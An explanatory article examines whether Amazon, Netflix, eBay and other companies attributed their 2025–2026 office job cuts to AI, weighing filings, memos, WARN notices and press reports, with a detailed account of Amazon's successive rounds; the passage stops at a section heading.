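# The October 2026 job cuts at Amazon, Netflix and eBay, and how far the companies tied them to AI

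## How a job cut can be connected to AI

In October 2026 three large American internet companies cut office jobs. Amazon confirmed two rounds of cuts without giving totals. Reuters put the first, in the division that runs the online shop, at fewer than 1,000 jobs and the second, in the devices business, at no more than 250. Netflix announced on 14 October that it would cut about 6% of its staff, roughly 1,000 jobs. eBay announced a cut of about 9% on 20 October, which Reuters estimated at some 1,100 jobs. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, put the month's technology job cuts above 5,000, a total that combines company disclosures, press estimates and layoff-tracker entries, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026).

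Much of the news coverage mentioned these cuts alongside the technology industry's spending on AI. Most of that spending is capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets, in this case data centres, their chips and their power supply. The jobs cut were corporate jobs, meaning office jobs rather than jobs in warehouses, delivery or shops. Whether the spending and the cuts are connected depends on what counts as a connection.

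### Four connections

The most direct connection is replacement, in which a company cuts a job because AI software now does enough of its work. Salesforce, a business software company, reduced its customer-support staff by 4,000, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he "needs less heads" as AI takes over some of the work, as Angelo recounted in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026). If AI replaced the workers, the cuts should fall on teams whose tasks the software performs, and the software should have been in use before the cuts. The jobs should then stay unfilled while the remaining staff complete as much work as before.

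A list of the teams that lost jobs is, on its own, weak evidence that AI led to the cuts. Amazon's first October round hit customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*. AI tools exist for all three kinds of work, but an ordinary reorganisation of the retail business could affect the same teams. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced US job cuts, and the labour-data company Lightcast argue that an employer who attributes cuts to AI needs a plan that names the work AI changes.

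A company may cut jobs to free cash for AI spending, whether or not AI can do the work of the people who leave. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he reports that announcements of AI-related cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment, and that some firms began dismissing people before they invested, to free up capital. Ma takes the correlation as a sign of deliberate strategy. It would also appear if executives had got into the habit of mentioning AI in every announcement, so the firms that cut first are better evidence of such a strategy.

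Signs that a company cut jobs to help pay for AI include capital spending that rises while payroll falls, cuts to teams whose work no AI system does, and work that slows or stops after the cuts. The size of the savings relative to the spending also matters. Cutting a thousand office jobs, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, saves $300 million a year, which is significant for a mid-sized company but very little against a data-centre budget of tens of billions.

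A company can also cut jobs to move staff budgets towards AI products, without AI taking over the work of the people who leave. Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division (virtual-reality worlds and headsets) in January 2026 as it redirected funding to AI devices, The Irish Times (2026) reported. Accenture, the consulting firm, made a similar shift in skills. It let 11,000 people go in 2025, told investors that it could not retrain them for AI work, and still planned to grow its headcount the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Amazon’s 14,000 job cuts say about a new era*. When a company makes this kind of shift, one product line should shrink while another grows, new vacancies should have different job titles, and total headcount should hold steady or recover.

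Lastly, a company can cut jobs because it expects productivity gains that have not arrived yet, which seems to be common. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate reductions and 21% large ones, according to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. Only 2% reported large reductions tied to AI that was actually in use, according to Cheapism. Executives may describe their own motives flatteringly, but saying they expect AI to help is less flattering than saying it already does the work, so the gap between 21% and 2% is easier to believe. Such cuts can be identified mainly by their timing, because they come before the software is in general use. If the gains then fail to appear, the company rehires, brings in contractors or falls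 behind.

### Ordinary causes

Companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of these were apparent in October. *아마존·넷플릭스 잇달아 감원…직원 수백명 해고* (2026), an article about the Amazon and Netflix cuts in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business daily, also mentions slowing growth in the time people spend watching Netflix and a remark by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, about over-hiring during the pandemic.

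| Ordinary cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Earlier over-hiring | Headcount had grown faster than revenue. The posts stay empty and output holds up. |
| Fewer layers of management | Managers lose their jobs more often than the people under them, and the remaining managers supervise larger teams. |
| Slower growth | Sales, users or viewing time weaken before the cut, and the weakest product lines lose most. |
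| A merger | Two departments do the same work after the deal, typically in finance, law or human resources, and one of them goes. |
| Investor pressure | A lagging share price or a demanding shareholder comes first, and the company announces a profit target along with the cut. |
| Moving work abroad | The same posts reopen in a cheaper country or at a contractor. |

Job cuts usually have several causes, and some are hard to tell apart from outside. A company with 500 more employees than it needs can dismiss them and produce as much as before, which is also what replacement by AI would look like. Distinguishing the two requires a record of the software doing the work, such as the share of customer queries it closes without a person, but companies seldom publish one. The other tests take time. eBay expects to complete most of its cuts only in the first quarter of 2027, so in December 2026 it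 is too early to know whether the jobs will stay unfilled or its output will hold up.

### How much weight a source carries

That leaves the companies' words, along with a few official documents and leaks.

A securities filing is the best source for the size, cost and timetable of a cut. US companies report large restructurings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, on a form called an 8-K, and they are legally liable for misleading statements in it. The form is less useful for explaining why a company made the cut, because lawyers keep the wording general. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that it would cut more than 40% of its workforce, at a cost of $450 million to $500 million. The reason it gave was a better fit with its "operating model and strategic priorities", and AI appears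 only in the standard list of risks. On the same day, Block's chief executive attributed the cut to AI in a letter to shareholders, but the company "furnished" that letter to the regulator instead of "filing" it, which exempts it from one of the liability provisions of securities law.

Despite the exemption, companies can face serious consequences if regulators think they have misled shareholders about the reasons for a cut, David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) warned. The same risk applies to quarterly earnings calls, where executives take questions from financial analysts. Executives tend to give more specific reasons there because analysts can press for detail, though the executives are also promoting the company's prospects to listeners.

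Shargel pointed out that employees tend to know how far their employer really uses AI, so an invented story about automation is hard to sustain in a memo to staff. The memo's writer also chooses words to keep up the morale of those who stay. A spokesperson's statement usually confirms that a cut took place and adds a phrase about priorities, which commits the company to little beyond the cut itself.

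A WARN notice is the advance notice that US law requires larger employers to give of a mass layoff. It is a reliable source for the places, dates and numbers of job cuts. Salesforce's notices of August 2026, for example, listed 133 job cuts in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue, effective 5 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026). WARN notices cover only jobs in the United States, and federal law does not require employers to explain the business reason for the cuts.

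Anonymous sources often supply the first figures for a job cut, and they supplied the only totals for Amazon's October rounds. Such figures can be badly wrong. *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 7 February 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that up to a tenth of Block's staff were at risk. Nineteen days later, Block announced a cut of more than 40%. The sources may well have accurately described the plan they knew about.

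### Four grades of attribution

What a company itself says about AI's part in a cut falls into one of four grades, and the most explicit statement decides which.

- AI named as a cause: the company gives AI as a reason. Angi, an online marketplace for home repairs, cut about 350 jobs in January 2026 "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements", a statement that Duarte (2025) collected in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*.
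- AI mentioned as background: the company talks about AI around the time of the cut without blaming it. TomTom, the Dutch navigation company, reorganised in October 2026 at the expense of about 200 roles, and in the accompanying results it pointed to opportunities for AI in automated driving.
- AI not mentioned: ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026, and its finance chief spoke of reducing layers and letting engineers do their work, according to Quartz.
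- AI denied as a cause: HubSpot, a marketing-software company, cut about 7% of its staff in October 2026, and its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, said that efficiency gains from AI did not drive the decision.

Rangan denied that AI was replacing workers, but she also described a strategic shift involving AI, as EconoTimes noted. Her denial leaves open the possibility that budgets moved towards AI products, which is why a denial has to be checked against each of the four connections.

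The grades cover only what the companies themselves said. "AI-attributed cut" is a looser category that includes any cut for which the employer, or whoever compiles the count, names AI as a reason. Many such counts come from layoff trackers, which keep a running total of job cuts from company statements, press reports and official notices. Duarte set out to list layoffs for which companies directly named AI or automation, but his list includes ASML, with a quotation from its finance chief that doesn't mention AI.

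### Why companies overstate or understate AI's part

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for a job cut that has other causes. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* explains that the phrase first described companies that falsely claimed to use AI in their products, and that its meaning has since shifted to layoffs. The research firm Forrester also applies it to cuts made too early in the hope of AI gains, according to Fortune (2026). That stretches the term, because an executive who sincerely expects the gains may be wrong about the future but is not misstating the reason for the cut.

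AI washing is usually explained as a way to impress investors. A company that blames job cuts on over-hiring admits that it planned badly, while one that cites AI looks modern and able to raise its margins. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", Fortune (2026) reported. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that economists also found it odd that US employers cited AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, when tariffs weighed on many businesses that year.

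Investors do not reliably reward companies for linking job cuts to AI. Ma found an average share-price reaction close to zero. Of 23 large US companies that announced AI-related layoffs, 56% had share-price falls afterwards, averaging 25%, according to CNBC figures in TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). Other news must explain much of a fall that large. Executives still have a motive to link cuts to AI if they believe it will help, and a few conspicuous successes could sustain that belief.

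Companies also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited by Quartz, the share of employees worried about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%. A company that says AI replaced some of its workers can expect resentment from the remaining staff, who are supposed to adopt it. It also gives politicians who want to restrict AI an example to cite. In China there is a legal reason as well, because a court ruled that companies cannot replace workers simply because AI does the job better, Tom's Hardware reported. Whether a company mentions AI is therefore weak evidence of whether AI played a part in its job cuts.

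### Block, which named AI outright

The clearest case of 2026 is Block. On 26 February its co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote to shareholders (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2026). Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather act early than be forced to change later. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the next day.

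Block had some evidence to offer, as its engineers were each producing over 40% more finished code than in September, Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026) reported. That figure measures only engineering output, not whether AI could do the work of the other people who left. The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that managers had built the plan from the ground up, with no percentage target from above. But seven employees interviewed by Business Insider could not explain how the transformation would work, according to Bersin, in *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*. Block even dismissed people who were building its own AI agent, Fortune (2026) found.

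The job cut at Block also had ordinary causes. Dorsey conceded that it was partly a correction of over-hiring during the pandemic. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block employed 13,000 people in late 2023, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

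The business has not visibly suffered since. In August Dorsey said that Block was shipping products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). On 3 November the company raised its profit forecast for the year after quarterly gross profit grew 22% (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). These results are consistent with Dorsey's account, but also with Block simply having employed too many people.

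On 4 November Block cut jobs again, in customer operations, risk operations and learning content. In its notice to staff, the company referred to "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI, according to Baller Alert, which cited Business Insider. In December Dorsey explained the February cut by pointing to a chain of command that slowed down information and a model with fewer bosses, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). He has shifted his emphasis from software to management layers, although his original post already paired AI tools with "smaller and flatter teams".

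## June 2025 to September 2026: Amazon's earlier cuts and its changing explanations

Like Dorsey at Block, Amazon's executives have cited both AI and surplus layers of management to explain job cuts. At Amazon, the complaint about layers came first. In 2024 the chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that years of fast hiring had added a lot of managers, and with them "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He told each part of the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, which would mean about 13% fewer managers if the number of individual contributors stayed the same. He mentioned generative AI only in a list of newer investments.

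Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to figures from The Information cited by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The company cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023.

### The June 2025 forecast

On 17 June 2025 Jassy sent staff a long message about generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Most of the message described products, but towards the end he wrote that some of Amazon's existing work would require "fewer people" and other kinds of work would require more. He said it was hard to know the net effect, but he expected "efficiency gains" from AI to reduce the total corporate workforce over the next few years.

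For the head of such a large company, this is an unusually direct forecast that AI will replace workers, but Jassy gave no number of jobs, named no departments and set no date beyond "the next few years". He wrote that Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, and that these were a small fraction of what it would eventually build. Among the examples already in use inside the company, the closest to office work was a customer-service chatbot that Amazon had rebuilt with generative AI.

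Six weeks later, on the July earnings call, Jassy promised that AI would make employees' jobs more enjoyable. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ‘embrace’ AI*, took this as a change in tone. The June message had made much the same promise, but that passage drew less attention than the one about employing fewer people.

### Galetti's memo and the cut of 14,000

The press reported on the autumn cut before it happened. On 14 October, Fortune (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon was preparing to dismiss as much as 15% of its human-resources staff. On 27 October, Reuters reported a plan to cut up to 30,000 jobs across the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the aim was to make up for over-hiring during the pandemic and to limit costs.

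Amazon confirmed part of this on 28 October in a memo to staff, which it also published. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, wrote that the company would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. Fortune (2025) reported that this was about 4% of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees. Galetti presented the cut as a continuation of the effort to remove layers of management that Jassy had begun the year before. She said it would reduce bureaucracy and shift resources towards "our biggest bets", which she did not name.

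Galetti mentioned AI only near the end, where she anticipated the question of why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. "This generation of AI is the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet," she wrote, adding that it lets companies innovate much faster than before. She argued that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" because rivals with AI would move quickly, and fewer layers would help Amazon make decisions quickly too. She did not write that software had taken over the work of the people who were leaving.

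Two phrases in the memo may link AI more closely to job cuts. The "biggest bets" very likely included AI, since Jassy had written in June that Amazon was investing "quite expansively" in it. If so, Amazon moved some of its salary budget towards AI products. Galetti also expected Amazon to find further "efficiency gains" in 2026, "as Andy talked about earlier this year". If she meant the June message, where Jassy used the same phrase for gains from AI, she tied AI more closely to future cuts than to those she was announcing.

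Some coverage tied the cuts to AI much more firmly than Galetti had. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) reported that she had described the cuts as a response to automation and AI as well as an effort to reduce bureaucracy. According to Computer Weekly, she specified that Amazon's AI investments prompted and enabled the cut, but the sentence it quoted in support, the one about bureaucracy, layers and biggest bets, does not mention AI.

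### "It's culture"

On the earnings call of 30 October, two days after the memo, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. According to the transcript from Amazon (2025), Jassy replied that the announcement "was not really financially driven and it's not even really AI-driven", then added "not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture.

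News reports quoted these words accurately, but some of them misread "culture". Jassy said that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up with more people and more layers. The layers weaken the authority of the people who do the actual work, and decisions slow down. His 2024 note made the same argument, which amounts to two ordinary causes of job cuts, earlier over-hiring and too many managers. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) read it that way, and pointed to the hiring binges that technology companies went on as they came out of the pandemic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took Jassy to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit, "and nothing else", though he said nothing about whether individual people fitted in.

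The denial about money was also hedged with the word "really". Amazon was under no financial strain. Its quarterly revenue had risen 13% to $180.2 billion, and it could absorb a severance charge of $1.8 billion, GeekWire reported. But if each office job cost an assumed $300,000 a year, cutting 14,000 of them would save $4.2 billion a year, enough to cover the severance charge in about five months.

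In its most explicit statement, Amazon denied that AI was a cause of the October 2025 cut. Jassy made the denial in answer to a direct question, and he limited it to that moment. It does not cover Amazon's other cuts.

### January 2026: another 16,000

On 28 January 2026 Galetti announced a cut of about 16,000 roles. The memo, which Amazon (2026) published the same day, does not mention AI. Galetti gave the reason as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", where ownership means that the people who do the work also make the decisions about it. She explained the timing by saying that many teams had finished reorganising in October but others had not finished until January. The two cuts add up to 30,000, the figure Reuters had reported before either of them, which supports her account of a single plan in two stages.

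She also said readers might ask whether Amazon would now announce broad reductions every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, but every team would keep making "adjustments as appropriate".

Headlines about the January cut gave different reasons for it. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) used Amazon's stated reason. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* gave a different one, although the article opens by reporting that Amazon presented the cut as a way to reduce bureaucracy.

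Verdict, a business technology site, argued more fully that Amazon was cutting jobs to pay for AI. It said Amazon's profits fell far short of what its data centres required, so the company had to borrow, and lenders and investors wanted to see healthy finances. At the same assumed $300,000 per job, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $9 billion a year, about 8% of the $118 billion that Verdict gives as Amazon's maximum capital spending for 2025. That would help Amazon's cash flow but wouldn't determine whether it could build the data centres, so the motive is possible but the case for it is not compelling.

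Jassy himself continued to attribute the cuts to over-hiring. At the World Economic Forum in Davos early in 2026, he again complained about pre-meetings for pre-meetings, according to IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out*. The article also reports that requests for extra staff took longer to be approved or were never approved, so teams looked more efficient mainly because they had fewer people. Employees can credibly report seeing little automation in their own teams, but they know much less about why senior managers chose a particular number of cuts.

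### Which jobs went

Layoff notices (WARN notices) filed in Washington State, where Amazon has its main headquarters, give the most detail about which jobs were cut. The October 2025 notice covered 2,303 corporate employees, about a sixth of the cuts worldwide. More than 600 of them were software engineers and more than 500 had manager-level titles, according to GeekWire. The January 2026 notice covered another 2,198. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* gives the departure dates from the October notice.

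| | October 2025 notice | January 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in Washington State | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| Largest group | Software engineers, more than a quarter of the total | Software development roles |
| Managers | More than 500 manager-level titles | Many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams |
| Other jobs | Recruiting, human resources, marketing, advertising, legal, tax | Business intelligence, sales, marketing, quality testing, human resources, design |
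| Departures | 26 January to 26 May 2026 | 28 April to late June 2026 |

Amazon's explanation fits the managers on these lists, but it fits the engineers less well. Jassy had asked in 2024 for more individual contributors per manager, and dismissing an engineer who manages nobody lowers that ratio. Over-hiring would explain both groups, because a company that took on too many people probably took on too many of each. It would also explain the recruiters, since a company that plans to hire less needs fewer of them.

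AI coding tools are another possible explanation for the engineering cuts, and GeekWire mentioned them alongside the layoff figures. Amazon had introduced its own tool, Kiro, in July 2025, but three months is a short time for a new tool to take over the work of hundreds of engineers. Amazon was also reportedly considering an outside tool, Cursor, for its staff, which suggests it was probably still at an early stage of adoption. The notices also don't give engineers' share of Amazon's office staff in the state. Amazon employs more than 50,000 corporate workers in the Seattle region. If at least a quarter of them are engineers, then engineers lost jobs at or below the average rate, and the cut did not single them out.

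### The smaller cuts of 2026

After January, Amazon cut jobs in small batches and said little about each one. It cut some robotics jobs in March, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. In May it cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, the group that helps outside merchants join its marketplace, arrange logistics and manage their accounts. The company gave no figure beyond "a small number" (Vimal, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in Selling Partner Services division*). Its stated reason was that it regularly reviews its organisations and had decided after a recent review to eliminate some roles, according to a Business Insider report cited by Outlook Business.

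AI could have played a part here. In his June 2025 message, Jassy wrote that nearly half a million sellers were using Amazon's AI tools to create product listings. Those tools save sellers time, but Amazon has not disclosed whether they also reduced the number of questions that reached its staff. Bishop reported that Amazon cut jobs in support for outside sellers again in October 2026.

The July cut was unusual because it affected people who build AI. On 22 July Amazon eliminated jobs in its artificial general intelligence group, which develops its large AI models. The group is named after a hypothetical system with abilities at or above the human level. "We're sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers," a spokesman told Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*. The company did not disclose the number of jobs, and told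 Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that it was still investing in the areas most important to its customers' future. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) reports that employees who worked on adapting models for particular uses and on post-training, the later stage of refining a model's behaviour, wrote online that they had lost their jobs.

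The group's leadership had been changing for months. Rohit Prasad, who oversaw it, left at the end of 2025, and David Luan, who headed its research laboratory, left in February. In December Amazon had put the work under Peter DeSantis, together with chip development and quantum computing, Bensinger reported. A week after the cut, PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon was phasing out several of its own AI models. This suggests that Amazon was moving money from some AI projects to others. The cut is therefore poor evidence that AI replaces office workers, although headlines could accurately call it an AI job cut.

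### Where the statements conflict

Jassy could honestly have made both his forecast and his denial. In June 2025 he expected AI to shrink the workforce over several years, and in October he said that it was not yet doing so, "at least".

Galetti and Jassy made the same argument, although reporters quoted the sentence about AI from her memo and his denial from the call. Both executives treated AI as a reason to move quickly, and neither claimed that it had replaced the people who were leaving. Jassy finished his answer by saying that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean, flat and fast, a point Galetti had already made while naming AI.

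The statements about money are harder to reconcile. Reuters reported that Amazon wanted to limit costs, and Galetti wrote of shifting resources to bigger bets, but Jassy said the cut was not really financially driven. He may have meant only that Amazon was not short of money, which was true. But moving salary budgets to other projects is a financial decision, and if those projects were mostly AI, then AI had more to do with the cut than he suggested. Amazon has not published a breakdown that would settle this.

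In January, Galetti ruled out a plan for repeated "broad reductions". The cuts in March, May and July were narrow, so Amazon kept to her wording, though employees may reasonably have expected more from her promise. In May, The American Bazaar quoted an online forum user who guessed that Amazon was now laying people off in small batches instead of one massive round.

Over-hiring, and the management layers it created, explains most of these cuts. It came before the AI forecast, appears in nearly every explanation of the two large cuts, and fits the lists of jobs cut better than management layers alone. A shift of budgets towards AI probably contributed. The idea that AI replaced workers has the least support, because Amazon never named a team whose work software had taken over.

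### Why reporters kept returning to AI

Jassy's June message gave no date or number for the job cuts it forecast, so reporters could treat any later cut to the corporate workforce as the forecast coming true. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) noted in its first sentence that the cut came just months after his warning about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Amazon was correcting its over-hiring, then immediately described the same layoffs as an early look at AI's effects on workforces.

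Amazon's short statements about the smaller cuts added to the effect. When a spokesperson cites only a regular review or a sharper focus, reporters tend to fill most of the article with background. In July, Millward's background was that Amazon had been cutting tens of thousands of employees as it prioritised AI investment and after an industry-wide surge in hiring during the pandemic. That sentence is fair because it mentions both AI and the hiring surge, but a headline usually has room for only one of them, and AI is the newer story.

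## October to December 2026: Amazon's two October rounds and the one that followed

In the autumn of 2026 Amazon kept cutting office jobs in small batches and explaining each batch in a sentence or two, as it had since the spring. It confirmed rounds on 7 October, 28 October and 1 December. Anonymous sources put the 7 October and 1 December rounds at fewer than 1,000 jobs each, and press reports put the 28 October round at about 250. By those estimates, the three rounds cut at most about 2,250 jobs, or 0.6% of the roughly 350,000 corporate employees that Fortune counted in October 2025. The two large rounds before them cut 30,000 jobs, or almost 9%.

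### 7 October: the online shop

Business Insider reported the first round, and Amazon then confirmed it on a Wednesday, the second day of Prime Big Deal Days, one of the company's biggest sales of the year. Amazon described the number of jobs as small and said that most were in Stores, the unit that runs its main shopping website. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) put the number at fewer than 1,000, citing one person familiar with the matter, and reported that employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom had lost their jobs.

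Posts from an internal Slack channel suggested that the cuts affected customer service and selling partner services (support for outside merchants), which had already lost jobs in May. KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026) also lists engineering. A spokesperson said Amazon had adjusted parts of Stores because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities", but did not name them.

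"Fewer than 1,000" is an upper limit, but news reports soon treated it as a total. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) appeared within hours, and by the end of the month other reports gave the figure as "about 1,000". The real number may be much lower. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reported that a notice to Washington State, made public on 3 November, listed about 95 jobs, and that Amazon confirmed they were part of the October retail round. Washington accounted for 16% of the jobs cut in the October 2025 round and 14% in the January 2026 round. At those shares, 95 jobs in the state would mean about 580 to 690 worldwide. This estimate is rough because the latest round may have cut a larger share of jobs in India and the UK.

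According to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), the 95 people had at least 90 days' notice, and the first of them leave on 7 December. If both details are right, Amazon told some of them in early September, a month before the round became public.

Replacement by AI is easiest to imagine in customer service and seller support, where Amazon already had AI tools. The timing could support that reading if the employees who left answered shoppers' questions, since a company is unlikely to dismiss such people in the middle of a sale unless something else is doing their work. But the reports do not specify whether the customer-service employees dealt with shoppers, managed those who did, or worked on the systems behind them. Amazon also has not said how many queries its software now closes without a person.

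Weak sales explain the cut poorly. Sales rose only 6% in North America and 5% in the rest of the world in the third quarter, which ended a week before the cut, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). But most large countries had held Prime Day, the main summer sale, in the second quarter instead of the third. Amazon estimated that its total growth would have been about four percentage points higher without this shift. Nearly all of that difference comes from the retail business, which would then have grown by roughly 11%.

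### 28 October: the devices business

Three weeks later Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, the division behind the Kindle e-readers and the Alexa voice assistant. *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (Quasim, 2026) reported that most were in software development. A spokesperson said the change would help the division run more efficiently and match its workforce to its product plans. Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president in the division, told staff that a thorough review of its structure led to the cuts. Employees learned of the cuts by text message and email early that morning.

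AI coding tools are a more plausible explanation for these cuts than for the engineering cuts of October 2025, because Amazon's own tool, Kiro, had been available for fifteen months by then. But neither the spokesperson nor Robinson said that any tool was doing the developers' work.

The timing of product launches may also explain the cut. Amazon had launched new Kindles and tablets in the preceding weeks, and on the day of the cut it introduced an alarm clock and a photo frame with Alexa. Once the software for a batch of devices has shipped, a division may need fewer developers until work on the next batch begins. This is also a guess, because Amazon didn't explain what the cuts would mean for individual products, but it fits the spokesperson's remark about product plans. If it is right, the division should start hiring developers again as it prepares its next devices.

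### 1 December: books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources

The third round came during re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the cuts reached books, Kindle, Amazon Business (which sells supplies to companies) and human resources. A source again told Reuters that fewer than 1,000 jobs were affected. GeekWire reported a few hundred, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026), and the two figures are compatible.

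Amazon's spokesman, Brad Glasser, repeated the October sentence about structure and priorities almost word for word. He added a sentence before it, telling KIRO 7 that Amazon was always looking at its team structures so that it could "move fast as we innovate for customers".

Some of these teams have ordinary reasons to shrink. As in the earlier rounds, reduced hiring would explain the cuts in human resources. Free Press Journal's *Amazon Layoffs* notes that Amazon also plans to close its Kindle e-book store in India on 27 February, but has not connected the closure with the cuts. The books division, which includes Kindle and the book-review site Goodreads, had already lost jobs in June 2025, according to the same article. Repeated small cuts to an older product line look more like Amazon scaling it back than software taking over its work. They would also be consistent with Amazon moving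 the money to AI.

### The denial that nobody quotes

In December, Grace L. (2026) wrote in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* that the company was making a point of saying that AI had nothing to do with the cuts. The article does not quote anyone from Amazon saying so. Its only quotations are Glasser's sentences about structure, priorities and a "relatively small number of roles", which the other reports of the round also quote. EconoTimes, writing a day later, stated only that Amazon had not named AI as a direct cause.

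Grace L.'s explanation of the cuts probably comes from the previous year. It says Amazon wanted a leaner structure and less of the bureaucracy that built up during the pandemic, which is how its executives explained the 30,000 earlier cuts. Jassy also said in October 2025 that the first of those cuts was not really driven by AI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated his denial when it covered the January round. A spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, was more guarded. "AI is not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions," she said, according to techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, a copy of an October 2025 news article. Her wording implies that Amazon may have cut a minority of the jobs because of AI, but she gave no specifics. Neither she nor Jassy was referring to events in 2026.

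Amazon's December cuts were a new round, and there is no denial on record for either October or December. In the same article as the supposed denial, Grace L. reports that Amazon told MyNorthwest, a Seattle news site, that the December layoffs were part of cuts it had already announced. If so, the supposed denial could apply to October too. But Amazon was talking about the 95 Washington jobs in the November notice. KIRO 7 published the remark on the same page as the news of the December round, which may explain the confusion.

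### A grade for each round

| Round | Jobs | Teams | Reason Amazon gave | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Fewer than 1,000 | Customer service, seller support, retail engineering | A structure better suited to its priorities | AI not mentioned |
| 28 October | About 250 | Devices and services, mostly software development | Efficiency and a closer fit with product plans | AI not mentioned |
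| 1 December | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources | Moving fast, and a structure better suited to its priorities | AI not mentioned |

The grade for 28 October is the most open to argument. Amazon published its quarterly results the next day, and Jassy spent much of the call with analysts on AI. Those remarks don't count towards the grade "AI mentioned as background", because the date of the results was fixed in advance and Amazon's executives talk about AI whenever they present results. TomTom received that grade because its remarks about AI accompanied the news of its reorganisation. If any remark about AI in the same week were enough, every job cut at a company that sells AI would qualify, and the grade would be of little use.

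The grade for 1 December is based only on Glasser's words. It would change to "AI denied as a cause" if someone produced the statement that Grace L. describes.

### The $220 billion in the headline

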